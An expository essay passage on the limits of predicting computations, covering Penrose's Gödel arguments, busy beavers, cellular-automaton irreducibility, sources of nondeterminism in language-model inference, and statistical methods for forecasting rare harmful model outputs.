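Penrose takes another objection more seriously, that mathematicians may be following a procedure nobody knows. He replies that natural selection could hardly have produced a procedure powerful enough to establish results like Goodstein's theorem, because it would have been of no use to our ancestors. The theorem is about sequences of whole numbers. We write a number as a sum of powers of 2, writing the exponents in the same way, then change every 2 to a 3 and subtract 1. Next we change every 3 to a 4 and subtract 1, and so on. Starting from 3, we get 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Starting from 4, we get 26, 41, 60 and then much larger numbers, but every such sequence eventually reaches 0. This can't be proved from the usual axioms of arithmetic, yet mathematicians can see that it is true.

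Evolution could have given humans general abilities to reason and learn that later turned out to work for mathematics. Penrose himself thinks that evolution favoured conscious understanding because it was useful for things other than mathematics. A computer could also prove Goodstein's theorem. The theorem has a proof in standard set theory, so a program that searched through all proofs from those axioms would eventually find one.

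Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that *Shadows of the Mind* contains a second Gödel argument, which had been widely ignored and he found more interesting. In outline, suppose a mathematician called Anna is certain that she is sound. She assumes for the sake of argument that she is a program F. Then F must be sound, and so must F with the extra axiom "Anna is F". Gödel's theorem gives her a truth that this larger system can't prove. But the system was supposed to include everything she could work out from her assumption, so she concludes that she isn't F.

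The weak point is Anna's certainty that she is sound, which leads to a contradiction even without assuming that she is a program. The sentence "Anna will never be certain of this sentence" shows why. If she were certain of it, it would be false, and she is certain that she is never certain of anything false. So she concludes that she will never be certain of it. But that is what the sentence says, so now she is certain of it, and it is false. If Anna is sound and can reason this way, she can't also be certain that she is sound. The contradiction therefore gives her no reason to reject the assumption that she is a program.

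### What Gödel concluded

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion from his theorem. In a 1951 lecture he said that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are questions about whole-number solutions to equations that no humanly conceivable proof could settle, or both. He thought the first more probable, on philosophical grounds. The first would follow if people could in principle answer every mathematical question, as David Hilbert believed, but Copeland and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could establish that.

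Even if the mind surpasses every machine, physics could still be computable if the mind is more than the brain. Gödel thought that the brain was "a computing machine connected with a spirit", and Lucas thought that no scientific enquiry could ever exhaust the human mind. Penrose wants a physical explanation of consciousness, so he can't accept either view.

### The argument proves too much

Copeland and colleagues think the central difficulty is that Penrose's argument would also rule out the kind of non-computable physics he hopes to find. They use Turing's idea of an oracle machine, a Turing machine with at least one extra operation that no ordinary Turing machine can carry out. A first-order oracle machine can determine in a single step whether any ordinary program halts. A second-order machine can do the same for programs that use the first-order oracle, and so on without end.

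The earlier proof still works unchanged if A, k and all the programs they examine can use the first-order oracle. If A is sound, k runs forever on its own text and A can't establish this. So if mathematicians could know that A was sound, they would again see a truth that A can't establish. By Penrose's reasoning, their understanding can't come from an oracle machine of any order, so even a brain that could use the law of his first invented universe to solve the halting problem wouldn't be powerful enough to produce it.

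Penrose noticed this difficulty in 1994. He suggested that human understanding need not be as powerful as any oracle machine, and that the laws need only be "not equivalent to any specific oracle machine". Copeland and colleagues take him to mean that the physics of the mind might be harder than anything a Turing machine can compute but easier than the halting problem. Logicians have known since 1957 that such problems exist. But one can define an oracle machine that solves such a problem and nothing harder, and the argument applies to that machine as well.

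In 2012 Penrose considered a "cautious oracle", which may answer "true" or "false", report that it can't answer, or never finish. He found that, by the same reasoning, human understanding exceeds this oracle's abilities too. He concluded that consciousness involves a never-ending ability to "stand back" from whatever one was considering before, and admitted that it is hard to imagine how to build this into a physical theory.

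Penrose could avoid the difficulty by saying that mathematicians rely on an oracle they can't know to be sound. But then anyone who thinks the brain is computable can say the same about its program. Gödel's theorem would no longer support either side, and Penrose would have to rely on his argument about natural selection.

None of this proves that the brain is computable. Copeland and colleagues treat that as an empirical question, and say that there isn't "a shred of empirical evidence" that the brain is not computable. Turing was less sure that it is computable than Penrose supposed. In a 1951 radio lecture, Turing suggested that quantum mechanics might prevent a computer from simulating a brain. Copeland and colleagues also take the undecidability of the spectral gap as a hint that non-computable brains might even be consistent with present quantum theory. The hint is weak, because a program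 can compute the gap of any finite sample, and brains are finite.

### Does undecidability rule out a simulated universe?

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025), Faizal, Krauss and colleagues go further than Penrose and conclude that our universe can't be a computer simulation. They represent a theory of quantum gravity as a finite list of axioms with mechanical rules of proof. If the theory is consistent and includes arithmetic, Gödel's theorem implies that it leaves some truths unproved. They say that these truths correspond to physical facts, such as the exact microscopic states of particular black holes. They then add a "truth predicate", a list of truths that no program can generate, and claim that nature contains it. A simulation could reproduce only the computable part of nature, so they call the simulation hypothesis "logically impossible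 rather than merely implausible". Castanet's *UBCO study debunks the idea that the universe is a computer simulation* presented this as a mathematical proof.

Redden (2025) argues in *Provability vs. Execution* that the existence of truths nobody can prove doesn't imply that there are events no program can produce. His example is the Game of Life. No algorithm can always tell whether a pattern will ever settle down, but a computer can still work out each new generation from the rules. To show that a computer can't simulate our universe, one would have to show that the step from one state to the next depends on the answer to an undecidable question.

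This seems to be the decisive objection. Suppose a pattern in the Game of Life never settles down, and a given set of axioms can't prove this. A computer running the pattern doesn't leave that truth out, because its run never settles down either. Redden is less convincing when he says the Church–Turing thesis prevents anyone from building a machine more powerful than Turing's, because the thesis is about people following rules, not about what nature allows.

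The claim about black holes also lacks support. Gödel's theorem provides unprovable statements about whole numbers, and Faizal and colleagues don't derive a fact about any black hole from one. They also misstate a theorem about complexity, meaning the length of the shortest program that prints a given text. Gregory Chaitin showed that a theory can't prove that a particular text has a complexity above a certain limit. Faizal and colleagues write that a theory can't settle any statement whose own complexity is above the limit. But if n is a long enough random number, the statement "n = n" is above the limit and easy to prove.

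Faizal and colleagues cite undecidable problems in physics as evidence that nature is non-computable, such as the spectral gap and whether a system of many particles settles into thermal equilibrium. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, quoted in Skeptophilia's *The incomplete algorithm* (2025), objects that such results always involve taking some quantity to infinity, and that nobody has ever measured a quantity that is provably uncomputable. She concludes that the paper assumes what it sets out to prove. She also suggests, perhaps not very seriously, that the lack of such measurements might mean that we are part of an algorithm. That lack is weak evidence, since any finite list of measurements is computable whatever the laws of physics are.

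Faizal and colleagues rely on Lucas and Penrose for the claim that people can grasp truths that no algorithm can reach. If that were true, and brains were purely physical, an ordinary computer couldn't simulate a universe with people in it. But the reason would be a non-computable process in the brain, not the incompleteness of a theory of quantum gravity. Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, assumes the opposite, the physical Church–Turing thesis, and uses it to investigate what a simulated universe would involve.

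## Is a finite digital machine always predictable?

The computers people build have a fixed amount of memory, so the halting problem is solvable for them. Suppose a deterministic machine receives no outside input and has n bits of memory, counting everything that affects what it does next, such as its registers, its disk and its place in the program. It has at most 2ⁿ states, so it must halt or start repeating itself within 2ⁿ steps.

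Turing's argument still implies that a program able to check every n-bit machine needs roughly n bits of memory or more. If the checker fitted into n bits with a little room to spare, we could build the contrary program q inside the same n bits and get the same contradiction as before.

### Finding a loop with two copies

Storing every past state to spot a repeat would take far too much memory. A method usually credited to the computer scientist Robert Floyd needs only two copies of the machine. Both start in the same state, and in each round the slow copy takes one step and the fast copy takes two. If the fast copy halts, the machine halts. If the two copies are in the same state after any round, the machine is in a loop.

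Take a machine with three bits, whose state s is a number from 0 to 7. At each step it replaces s with the remainder when s² + s + 1 is divided by 8, and it halts if it reaches 6. Starting from 0, it goes through 1, 3, 5, 7, 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on.

| Round | Slow copy | Fast copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 |

The copies meet in round 4, so the machine never halts. The method always works because, once both copies are in the loop, the fast one gains only one place on the slow one each round, so it can't jump over it. They meet within 2ⁿ rounds.

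We can show without running this machine that it can't reach 6. One of s and s + 1 is always even, so s² + s is even and s² + s + 1 is odd. Every state after the first is therefore odd. The same argument would work if the machine had a million bits, when running two copies until they met might be impractical.

### How long can a small machine run?

In 1967, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky warned against giving too much weight to the fact that finite machines must halt or repeat. A machine with a million two-state parts has 2^1,000,000 states, a number with about 300,000 digits. He said that even if the machine ran at the frequency of cosmic rays, going through them all could take vastly longer than galaxies take to evolve.

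The same is true of a much smaller machine. One kilobyte is 8,192 bits, which allows 2⁸¹⁹², or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, states. At a billion steps per second, visiting all of them would take more than 10²⁴⁴⁹ years. A kilobyte counter that starts at zero, adds 1 at each step and halts when it is full would take that long, because it passes through every state. Even a 64-bit counter would take 585 years.

Calude and colleagues cite Daniele Mundici's physical limit on computation, under which n steps using energy E take a time of at least n²ħ/E. They conclude that computations of more than 10³⁰ steps are infeasible. That seems too strict, because by this formula 10³⁰ steps in a year would need about 3 × 10¹⁸ joules, less than 1% of the energy people use in a year. But by the same formula, even a computer that used all the energy in the observable universe, about 10⁷⁰ joules, for as long as the universe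 has existed could perform only about 10⁶¹ steps.

Some long runs are easy to predict, though. For example, we know exactly when the kilobyte counter will halt. Prediction is hard when a machine runs for a long time and has no pattern that we can find. If we chose each state's successor at random and then kept it fixed, a kilobyte machine would typically repeat a state only after about 10¹²³³ steps, the square root of the number of states.

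### Input and extra storage

A laptop is not a closed machine, because its next state also depends on keystrokes, network messages and the time, so returning to an earlier state doesn't prove that it will loop forever. A program waiting for a password may return to the same state a million times, then stop when somebody types the password.

If the input comes from another finite deterministic machine in a known state, we can treat the two as one larger closed machine. Otherwise, we can still ask whether *any* sequence of inputs could lead to a given state. A program can check this by listing the states the machine could reach in one step, then in two, and so on until no new ones appear. This doesn't predict what a particular user will type.

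Extra storage makes more difference. Suppose a machine pauses whenever its disk is full and someone always connects another. No fixed n covers the whole run, so the halting problem is undecidable again. For any given number of disks, a program can work out whether the machine will halt, loop or need another disk. If the machine eventually halts, a program can find how many disks it needs by running it until it stops, but no computable function of the length of the machine's program gives an upper limit in advance.

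A machine with unlimited memory is often the better model, even though nobody can build one. Someone who writes a sorting program wants it to work for lists of any length, including on future computers with more memory, and a proof that ignores memory limits covers all these cases. It also distinguishes a program that finishes from one that stops only because it runs out of memory. For a particular device with a fixed amount of memory, such as a brake controller, the finite model is usually more useful.

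### Why bounded halting is hard in general

To study how the computing resources needed for prediction grow, we can let the amount of memory vary. The problem is then to decide, given a program, an input and a row of s marks, whether the program halts on that input using at most s squares of tape. This problem is in PSPACE because the two-copy method needs only about twice as much memory as the run itself.

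Bounded halting is also as hard as any other problem in PSPACE. If a problem is in PSPACE, some program solves it using, say, n³ squares on an input of length n. We can alter that program to halt if the answer is yes and loop forever if the answer is no. To solve the problem for a given input, we write down n³ marks and ask whether the altered program halts within that many squares. A fast method for bounded halting would therefore give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE, so bounded halting is PSPACE-complete.

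Some large cases of a problem can be solved even when the problem is complete for a class like this. The travelling salesman problem, which asks whether a route through given places can be shorter than a given length, is complete for NP in the same sense. According to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden in March 2003. By May 2004 researchers had proved that no route was shorter, after calculations that would have taken one of their computers about 85 years.

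### No shortcut works for every program

In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that computers can solve more problems if they have enough extra time. For example, some problems can be solved in n³ steps but not in n², where n is the length of the input.

The same idea limits prediction. Suppose a predictor could take any program that answers yes or no within T steps and always work out its answer in at most T/2 steps. As in the halting proof, we could then build a program q that uses the predictor to find out what a program answers when given its own text, and then gives the opposite answer. Apart from running the predictor, q only has to copy a text and reverse an answer, so it finishes within T steps if T is large enough. The predictor should therefore be right about q run on its own text, but q gives the opposite of whatever the predictor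 outputs. So no such predictor exists, and in general we can't find a program's answer much faster than by running it.

This theorem shows that every predictor is slow or wrong on some programs, but a given program may still have an excellent shortcut, as the kilobyte counter does. The theorem also applies only when the predictor and the program run on the same kind of machine. Someone with a computer ten times as fast can predict the slower computer by running the same program.

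Calude and colleagues used a different argument for their result, mentioned earlier, that a universal predictor is too slow for some tasks. For every output a universal computer U can produce, at least one program produces it in the shortest possible time. Suppose a predictor could obtain every program's output faster than the program itself does. U can imitate this predictor, so they treat U itself as a predictor. Given a fastest program for some output, U would then produce that output in less than the shortest possible time, which is impossible.

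The conclusion is correct but weak. The fastest way to produce a text may be to run a program that already contains the text and prints it. Nobody expects to produce the text faster than that, and a forecaster doesn't usually have a copy of the answer to print. Forecasters need to know whether they can beat a program that works its answer out slowly, and the argument about q is more relevant to that question. Calude and colleagues go too far when they suggest that algorithmic prediction is impossible even in a deterministic universe with computable laws.

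### What nobody has proved

Most computer scientists believe that bounded halting takes more than polynomial time, but nobody has proved it. The time hierarchy theorem only compares larger time limits with smaller ones. It doesn't show that a machine with polynomial memory and no time limit can solve more problems than a machine with polynomial time, so P and PSPACE might still be the same class.

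The best general result is much weaker. Spektrum's *Informatik* describes Ryan Williams's 2025 proof that a computation of t steps needs only about the square root of t in memory, apart from a logarithmic factor. Earlier methods saved far less memory. Since computers can provably solve more problems with more memory, it follows that some problems that need only n squares of memory must take nearly n² steps. *Unconditional Time and Space Complexity Lower Bounds for Intersection Non-Emptiness* (2025) uses this reasoning to prove lower limits on time for a PSPACE-hard problem, and the same reasoning works for bounded halting. The resulting limit is still far below the running time of the two-copy method, which can take exponentially many steps.

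Williams's result also means that a predictor can work with much less memory than one might expect, if it can take much longer than the run it predicts. *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)* (2026) proves a smaller saving for machines that toss coins and for quantum computers, with memory of order t/√(log t) for a run of t steps.

Some widely held assumptions about computational hardness turned out to be false in autumn 2026. One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. Under the hypothesis, the time needed grows as 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic announced algorithms that need only 2^(O(n/√(log n))) steps.

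In November, Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, extended this saving to every machine that may guess at each step. The obvious way to simulate t steps of such a machine is to try every sequence of guesses, which takes about 2ᵗ runs. They instead divided the run into blocks, listed every way the machine's heads could move between blocks, and turned each into a set of conditions that the new algorithms can check. This takes 2^(O(t/√(log t))) steps. If t is a million, √(log t) is only about 4.5, so the theorem is far from a practical shortcut. They also note that researchers had previously proved that guessing helps for running times of about n steps, but hardly beyond that.

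P versus NP remained open in early December 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, notes that the 372 mathematical results OpenAI released in October included no proof that P and NP differ, nor of some weaker statements. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that an Anthropic model proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that does not settle the original question. VP ≠ VNP means that calculating the permanent, a sum of products like the determinant but without the minus signs, takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications.

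Known lower limits on the number of gates in general circuits are still very modest. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* describes one from a proof about matrix multiplication. Under this limit, a circuit that checks a list of length n for duplicates needs at least about n(log n)^a gates, for some a above zero. Previously known limits for comparable problems grew only in proportion to n.

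"No method is always much faster than running the program" is a theorem, while "bounded halting takes exponential time" is a conjecture. The failure of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a good reason to distinguish the two claims.

### Busy beavers

Short programs with unlimited memory can run for an extraordinarily long time before halting. The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any Turing machine with n states and two symbols can take before halting when it starts on a blank tape. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

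No program can compute BB(n) for every n. If one could, we could decide whether any n-state machine halts on a blank tape by running it for BB(n) steps, because a machine still running after that would never halt. But this halting problem is undecidable. The same argument shows that BB(n) eventually exceeds every computable function of n.

The fifth Busy Beaver value is 47,176,870. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the machine that runs for this many steps in 1989, and its rule table has only ten entries. The hard part was proving that none of the nearly 17 trillion five-state machines runs longer before halting. An online collaboration finished the proof in 2024 and checked it with Coq, a program that verifies each logical step (bbchallenge Collaboration, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025, *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*). General methods dealt with almost all the machines,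 but a few needed their own proofs. Xu (2024), in *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number*, gave one for a machine that no known method could classify.

The six-state value is far larger. To state the current bound, we need a notation for towers of powers, in which 10↑↑3 means 10^(10^10) and 10↑↑n is a tower of n tens. A bound from 2022 was already a tower of more than 15 tens. As Quanta Magazine (2025) put it, one would run out of atoms in the universe before making any progress in writing it out. In June 2025 a contributor known as mxdys found a machine that runs for more than 10↑↑11,010,000 steps, and then another that gives:

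BB(6) > 10↑↑(10↑↑(10↑↑8.10))

The innermost number, A, is a tower of slightly more than eight tens. The second number, B, is a tower of A tens, and the bound is a tower of B tens. According to the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)*, this was still the record in November 2026.

The exact value may remain unknown for a long time. At the end of October 2026, the wiki listed 608 essentially different six-state machines that nobody had classified as halting or not. One of them, Antihydra, in effect starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. It halts if, at any point, more than twice as many odd numbers as even numbers have appeared. If odd and even numbers appear about equally often, this will almost certainly never happen, but nobody knows how to prove it. The problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, an open question about a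 similar sequence.

For machines with enough states, the standard axioms of set theory can't settle the value of BB(n). The 7,910-state machine from 2016 showed this for very large n, and Aaronson reports that Elliot Glazer has extended the result down to BB(230).

On a machine with n bits, any program that has not halted after 2ⁿ steps never will. Without a limit on memory, no computable formula can turn a program's length into such a waiting time. The five-state busy beaver champion uses about 12,000 squares of tape, or 1.5 kilobytes, and a modern computer can run it to the end in well under a second. The six-state champion would run out of memory on any computer that could ever exist.

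### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram argued more broadly, in the 1980s and then in his book *A New Kind of Science* (2002), that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no shortcut to predicting them. Finding the state of such a system after a million steps takes a million steps or an equivalent amount of work. He thought that these systems are common in nature and that this explains why scientists find complex systems so hard to model.

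Wolfram's main evidence came from the elementary cellular automata. These are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. A rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of the eight patterns three cells can have, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255. Some soon settle down or repeat, while others produce patterns that look random or contain moving structures that collide in complicated ways. He conjectured from experiments that most of these complex-looking rules are irreducible.

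However, a pattern that looks complex can still be predicted without running every step. Under rule 90, each cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and 0 otherwise. From a random start, the pattern looks random forever. Yet after 1,024 steps, a cell is 1 exactly when just one of the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right was 1 at the start. The same shortcut works for every power of 2, and we can combine these jumps to reach any other time. After a million steps, each cell depends on just 128 of the starting cells.

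Irreducibility is also hard to define exactly. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld call Wolfram's definition "somewhat loose", because running times on different kinds of computer are hard to compare. Wolfram also allowed irreducible systems some "superficial reducibility", without clearly distinguishing it from genuine reducibility. For lack of a better definition, Israeli and Goldenfeld treat a system as irreducible if its long-run behaviour is undecidable.

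That definition is precise, but it addresses a different question from Wolfram's claim, which is about how much computation it takes to find the state after, say, a million steps. A program can always find that state, whereas undecidability is about what happens if the system runs forever. The long-run behavior of a closed computer with a kilobyte of memory is decidable, but there may still be no practical way to predict it.

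A better approach is to ask how the amount of computation needed for prediction grows with the number of steps, T. In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods took this approach to rule 110, which Matthew Cook had proved to be Turing complete, and showed that predicting it is P-complete. This means that if using many processors at once could dramatically speed up the prediction, it could do the same for every problem in P. Most computer scientists think that is impossible, but it is another separation that no one has proved. The result supports Wolfram's view of rule 110, though it leaves room for smaller speed-ups.

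### Can a coarse description be predictable?

Scientists rarely want to know the exact state of every part of a system. For example, they predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether the behavior of all 256 elementary cellular automata can similarly be predicted without following every cell.

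They grouped the cells into blocks of N and looked for a way to give each block a simpler label, such as a single 0 or 1, so that the labels followed a cellular automaton rule of their own. For any starting state, running the original rule for N steps and then labelling the blocks had to give exactly the same result as labelling the blocks first and running the new rule for one step. They found suitable labels for 240 of the 256 original rules.

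Their best example is rule 146, which looks random. If we label a block of three cells 1 when all three are 1, and 0 otherwise, the labels follow rule 128, under which a cell stays 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. This works because under rule 146, three 1s in a row can only come from five 1s in a row one step earlier. Every run of three or more 1s therefore loses one cell at each end per step, so it is easy to calculate when the run will disappear. The labels leave out everything else, including the random-looking detail that made the rule seem unpredictable. It is also unknown whether rule 146 is irreducible.

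The result is weaker for rule 110, the only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld regarded as proven irreducible. The pattern 01010 may be present at the start, but the rule can never produce it. If we label each block of five cells 1 if it is 01010 and 0 otherwise, every label is 0 after the first step. This description is correct and fully predictable, but Israeli and Goldenfeld call it trivial. Their other descriptions of rule 110 kept much more detail but simplified it little. With blocks of 11 cells, for example, they could merge only 463 of the 2,048 possible patterns into others.

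They found no coarse description for 16 rules, including rule 30, a favourite example of Wolfram's, and couldn't tell whether this was for a deep reason or for lack of computing power. Four of the 16 were rule 154 and its mirror-image and colour-reversed versions, which Wolfram's scheme classes as simple. So failing to find a coarse description is not good evidence of complexity either.

Israeli and Goldenfeld are right that irreducibility in the full details doesn't rule out a simple law for some larger-scale feature. Even if the only way to get a system's exact state is to run it, it may still be possible to predict something useful about it. But asking for less detail doesn't always help. Whether a computation simulated by rule 110 has halted is a yes-or-no question, and no general shortcut can answer it.

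## Can the behaviour of a large learned system be known before it happens?

A trained language model is a very large finite digital machine. Its weights, often billions of numbers fitted to data, determine its response to a text. The model receives the text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a score for every token that could come next. At "temperature 0", the program always picks the token with the highest score, adds it to the text and repeats. At higher temperatures it picks tokens at random, favouring those with higher scores, but the random numbers come from a formula that starts from a chosen number, the seed. The weights, the input and the seed therefore determine the output.

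Anyone with a copy of a language model should be able to find out what it will write by running the copy first. Developers limit the length of the output, so the run always ends and the halting problem doesn't arise. In practice, though, the same model often produces two different texts from the same input, even at temperature 0.

### Why do identical requests get different answers?

Computers round after almost every addition, so the result of a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. In double precision, (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1, but (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0. Near 10¹⁶ the format can represent only even whole numbers, so the computer rounds 10¹⁶ + 1 down to 10¹⁶. Language models usually run in BF16, a much coarser format with 8 significant binary digits instead of 53.

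Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains that when a model generates text, the order of its additions depends on how many users' requests the server handles together in a batch. With a large batch, each part of the chip can add up a whole sum by itself. With a small batch, some parts would be idle, so the software splits each sum between them and adds the partial sums at the end. People often blame the chips, which do many additions at once and might combine the results in whatever order they finish, but repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip gives exactly the same result every time.

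The answer a user gets can depend on how busy the server is. The server as a whole is deterministic, since the same set of requests always produces the same outputs. But each user knows only their own request, which is only part of the complete state.

Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were the same for the first 102 tokens, after which the model wrote that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" in 992 of them and "New York City" in the other 8. When the lab rewrote the model's basic operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical.

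The number and type of chips also affect a model's output. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In BF16, one model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, or about three of the competition's 30 problems. The length of its answers typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. In FP32, a format with 24 significant binary digits, its accuracy was the same in every set-up. On a larger set of problems, over 90% of the model's answers differed somewhere in the text between set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

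### How does a rounding error change the text?

At temperature 0, a rounding error changes the text only if it changes which token has the highest score. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, so the model wrote "have" instead.

Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured how often this happens when the same model runs on three types of Nvidia chip. They compared the gap between the two highest scores with how much that gap shifted when the chip changed. The gap was typically 4 or more, which makes the top token at least 50 times as likely as the runner-up. In BF16 the typical shift was only about 0.06, too small to change most tokens. But answers contain many tokens, and some have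 very small gaps.

For small x, the fraction of tokens with a gap below x was roughly 0.1x. A shift of 0.06 is therefore large enough to matter for about 0.6% of tokens. Half of these shifts favour the runner-up, so the chance p that a given token changes is about 0.3%. The chance of at least one change in an answer of L tokens is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

For 1,000 tokens, this chance is about 95%. Cooper and colleagues found that between 31% and 100% of answers differed between at least two of the chips, depending on the model and the test. With 32-bit calculations the shift was about 0.00002, which by the same formula gives a chance of 0.1%. Ten times more precision means about ten times fewer changes, but at any finite precision, only adding the numbers in exactly the same way guarantees that there will be none.

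Two runs of a language model may produce the same text for hundreds of tokens and then suddenly differ, after which each run is continuing a different text. This is unlike the steady growth of errors that a Lyapunov exponent measures. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, compared answers from a busy server with answers to the same requests run one at a time. Many began with hundreds of matching tokens. After the first difference, most had almost no matching tokens before the next difference.

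When a model's text changes, its final answer often stays the same. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a model 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. The text changed for 790 problems, but the final answer changed for only 33.

### What does it cost to make outputs reproducible?

In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, a standard server took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests. The first reproducible version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42. Gond and colleagues found a similar slowdown when they tested a popular server program's deterministic mode. With 11 requests at once, the server normally produced 931 tokens per second. If one of the 11 needed a reproducible answer, the whole batch slowed to 415 tokens per second.

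LLM-42 first generates text quickly, without a fixed order of addition, then recalculates it in short stretches with a fixed order. If a token differs, the system discards that token and everything after it, then resumes generating from that point. Only requests that need a reproducible answer go through this check, and more than half of them pass without corrections.

Xin and colleagues reduced the slowdown further in November 2026. They noticed that many fast routines for adding numbers already give the same result whatever else is in the batch. Answers vary because the server switches between routines depending on the batch. Their system, Detent, fixes the few values that control this choice before the server starts. On average it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as a standard server, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing deterministic modes. It also reproduced randomly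 sampled answers exactly when given the same seeds.

Detent's guarantee holds only for one combination of model, chips, software and settings. Cooper and colleagues instead fixed the order of addition in the largest part of the calculation for all three types of chip. Only one of their 12 combinations of model and test still showed a difference, and only in one problem. They traced it to a part of the calculation they had not changed.

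### One output for a known input

Rounding is therefore a solvable engineering problem, and running a copy can give an exact forecast of one output. No general shortcut is much faster than running the program, but a single answer from a language model usually takes so little computation that this hardly matters.

The main obstacle is missing information. Most users of commercial models don't have the weights, and they may not know the full input either, because the company can add its own instructions. Even researchers can overlook part of the input. Cooper and colleagues found that one model's standard template inserts the current date into every prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, the prompts changed, and up to 38% of the model's answers differed between chips for that reason alone. They had to fix the date before they could measure the hardware's effect.

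An AI agent that browses websites or runs programs is harder to predict, because its later inputs include whatever those websites and programs return. A forecaster with a copy of the model can predict what the agent will do only if they also know these inputs.

### Behaviour on inputs nobody has tried

Developers want to know how a model will behave with millions of users whose requests they haven't seen. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. This number is finite, so the question isn't undecidable, but nobody can try every prompt. Without a proof that covers every input, developers have to test a sample.

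A small sample is weak evidence about rare failures. If a model fails on a fraction p of requests, the chance of seeing no failures in m independent tests is (1 − p)ᵐ. For p = 3/m this is about 5%, so a thousand tests without a failure can't confidently rule out a failure rate of 2 in 1,000. At that rate, a billion requests would produce about two million failures.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test. Instead of recording only whether a request produced the unwanted behaviour, they estimate the probability that it would. They then look at how the highest probabilities grow as the sample gets larger. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one request in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that for large n:

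−ln Q(n) ≈ C/nᶜ

where C and c are constants that they fit to the ten highest probabilities in the sample. Suppose, for example, that −ln Q is 16 for n = 100 and 8 for n = 1,000. The riskiest request in a thousand then produces the behaviour about once in 3,000 attempts, so testers who try each request once will probably miss it. But the formula gives 4 for n = 10,000 and 2 for n = 100,000, so the riskiest request in 100,000 would produce the behaviour about 14% of the time.

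The researchers tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, among other things. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to the whole sample, was less accurate and underestimated the risk much more often. They didn't test forecasts for billions of requests, and they assumed that later requests would come from the same source as the sample. People trying to misuse a model may instead change their requests until one works.

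*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studied how much the answers to a single request can vary. At temperature 0, one Llama model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

Sampling 10,000 answers takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues altered the model to give harmful answers more often, then corrected for the difference. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. For example, if 100 of 500 answers are harmful and each counts as a thousandth, the estimated failure rate is 0.1/500, or 1 in 5,000. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. They also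 found that innocent rewording of a prompt could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

A failure rate also depends on which prompts are counted. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) generates prompts from random numbers, which gives every prompt an exact probability. It finds rare behaviours in stages. If one prompt in ten produces an unusually long answer, and one in ten of those produces a much longer one, a much longer answer has a probability of 1 in 100. The estimates changed substantially when the prompts were generated in a different way. The paper presents the results as a way to compare models, not as estimates of how often users will see the behaviour.

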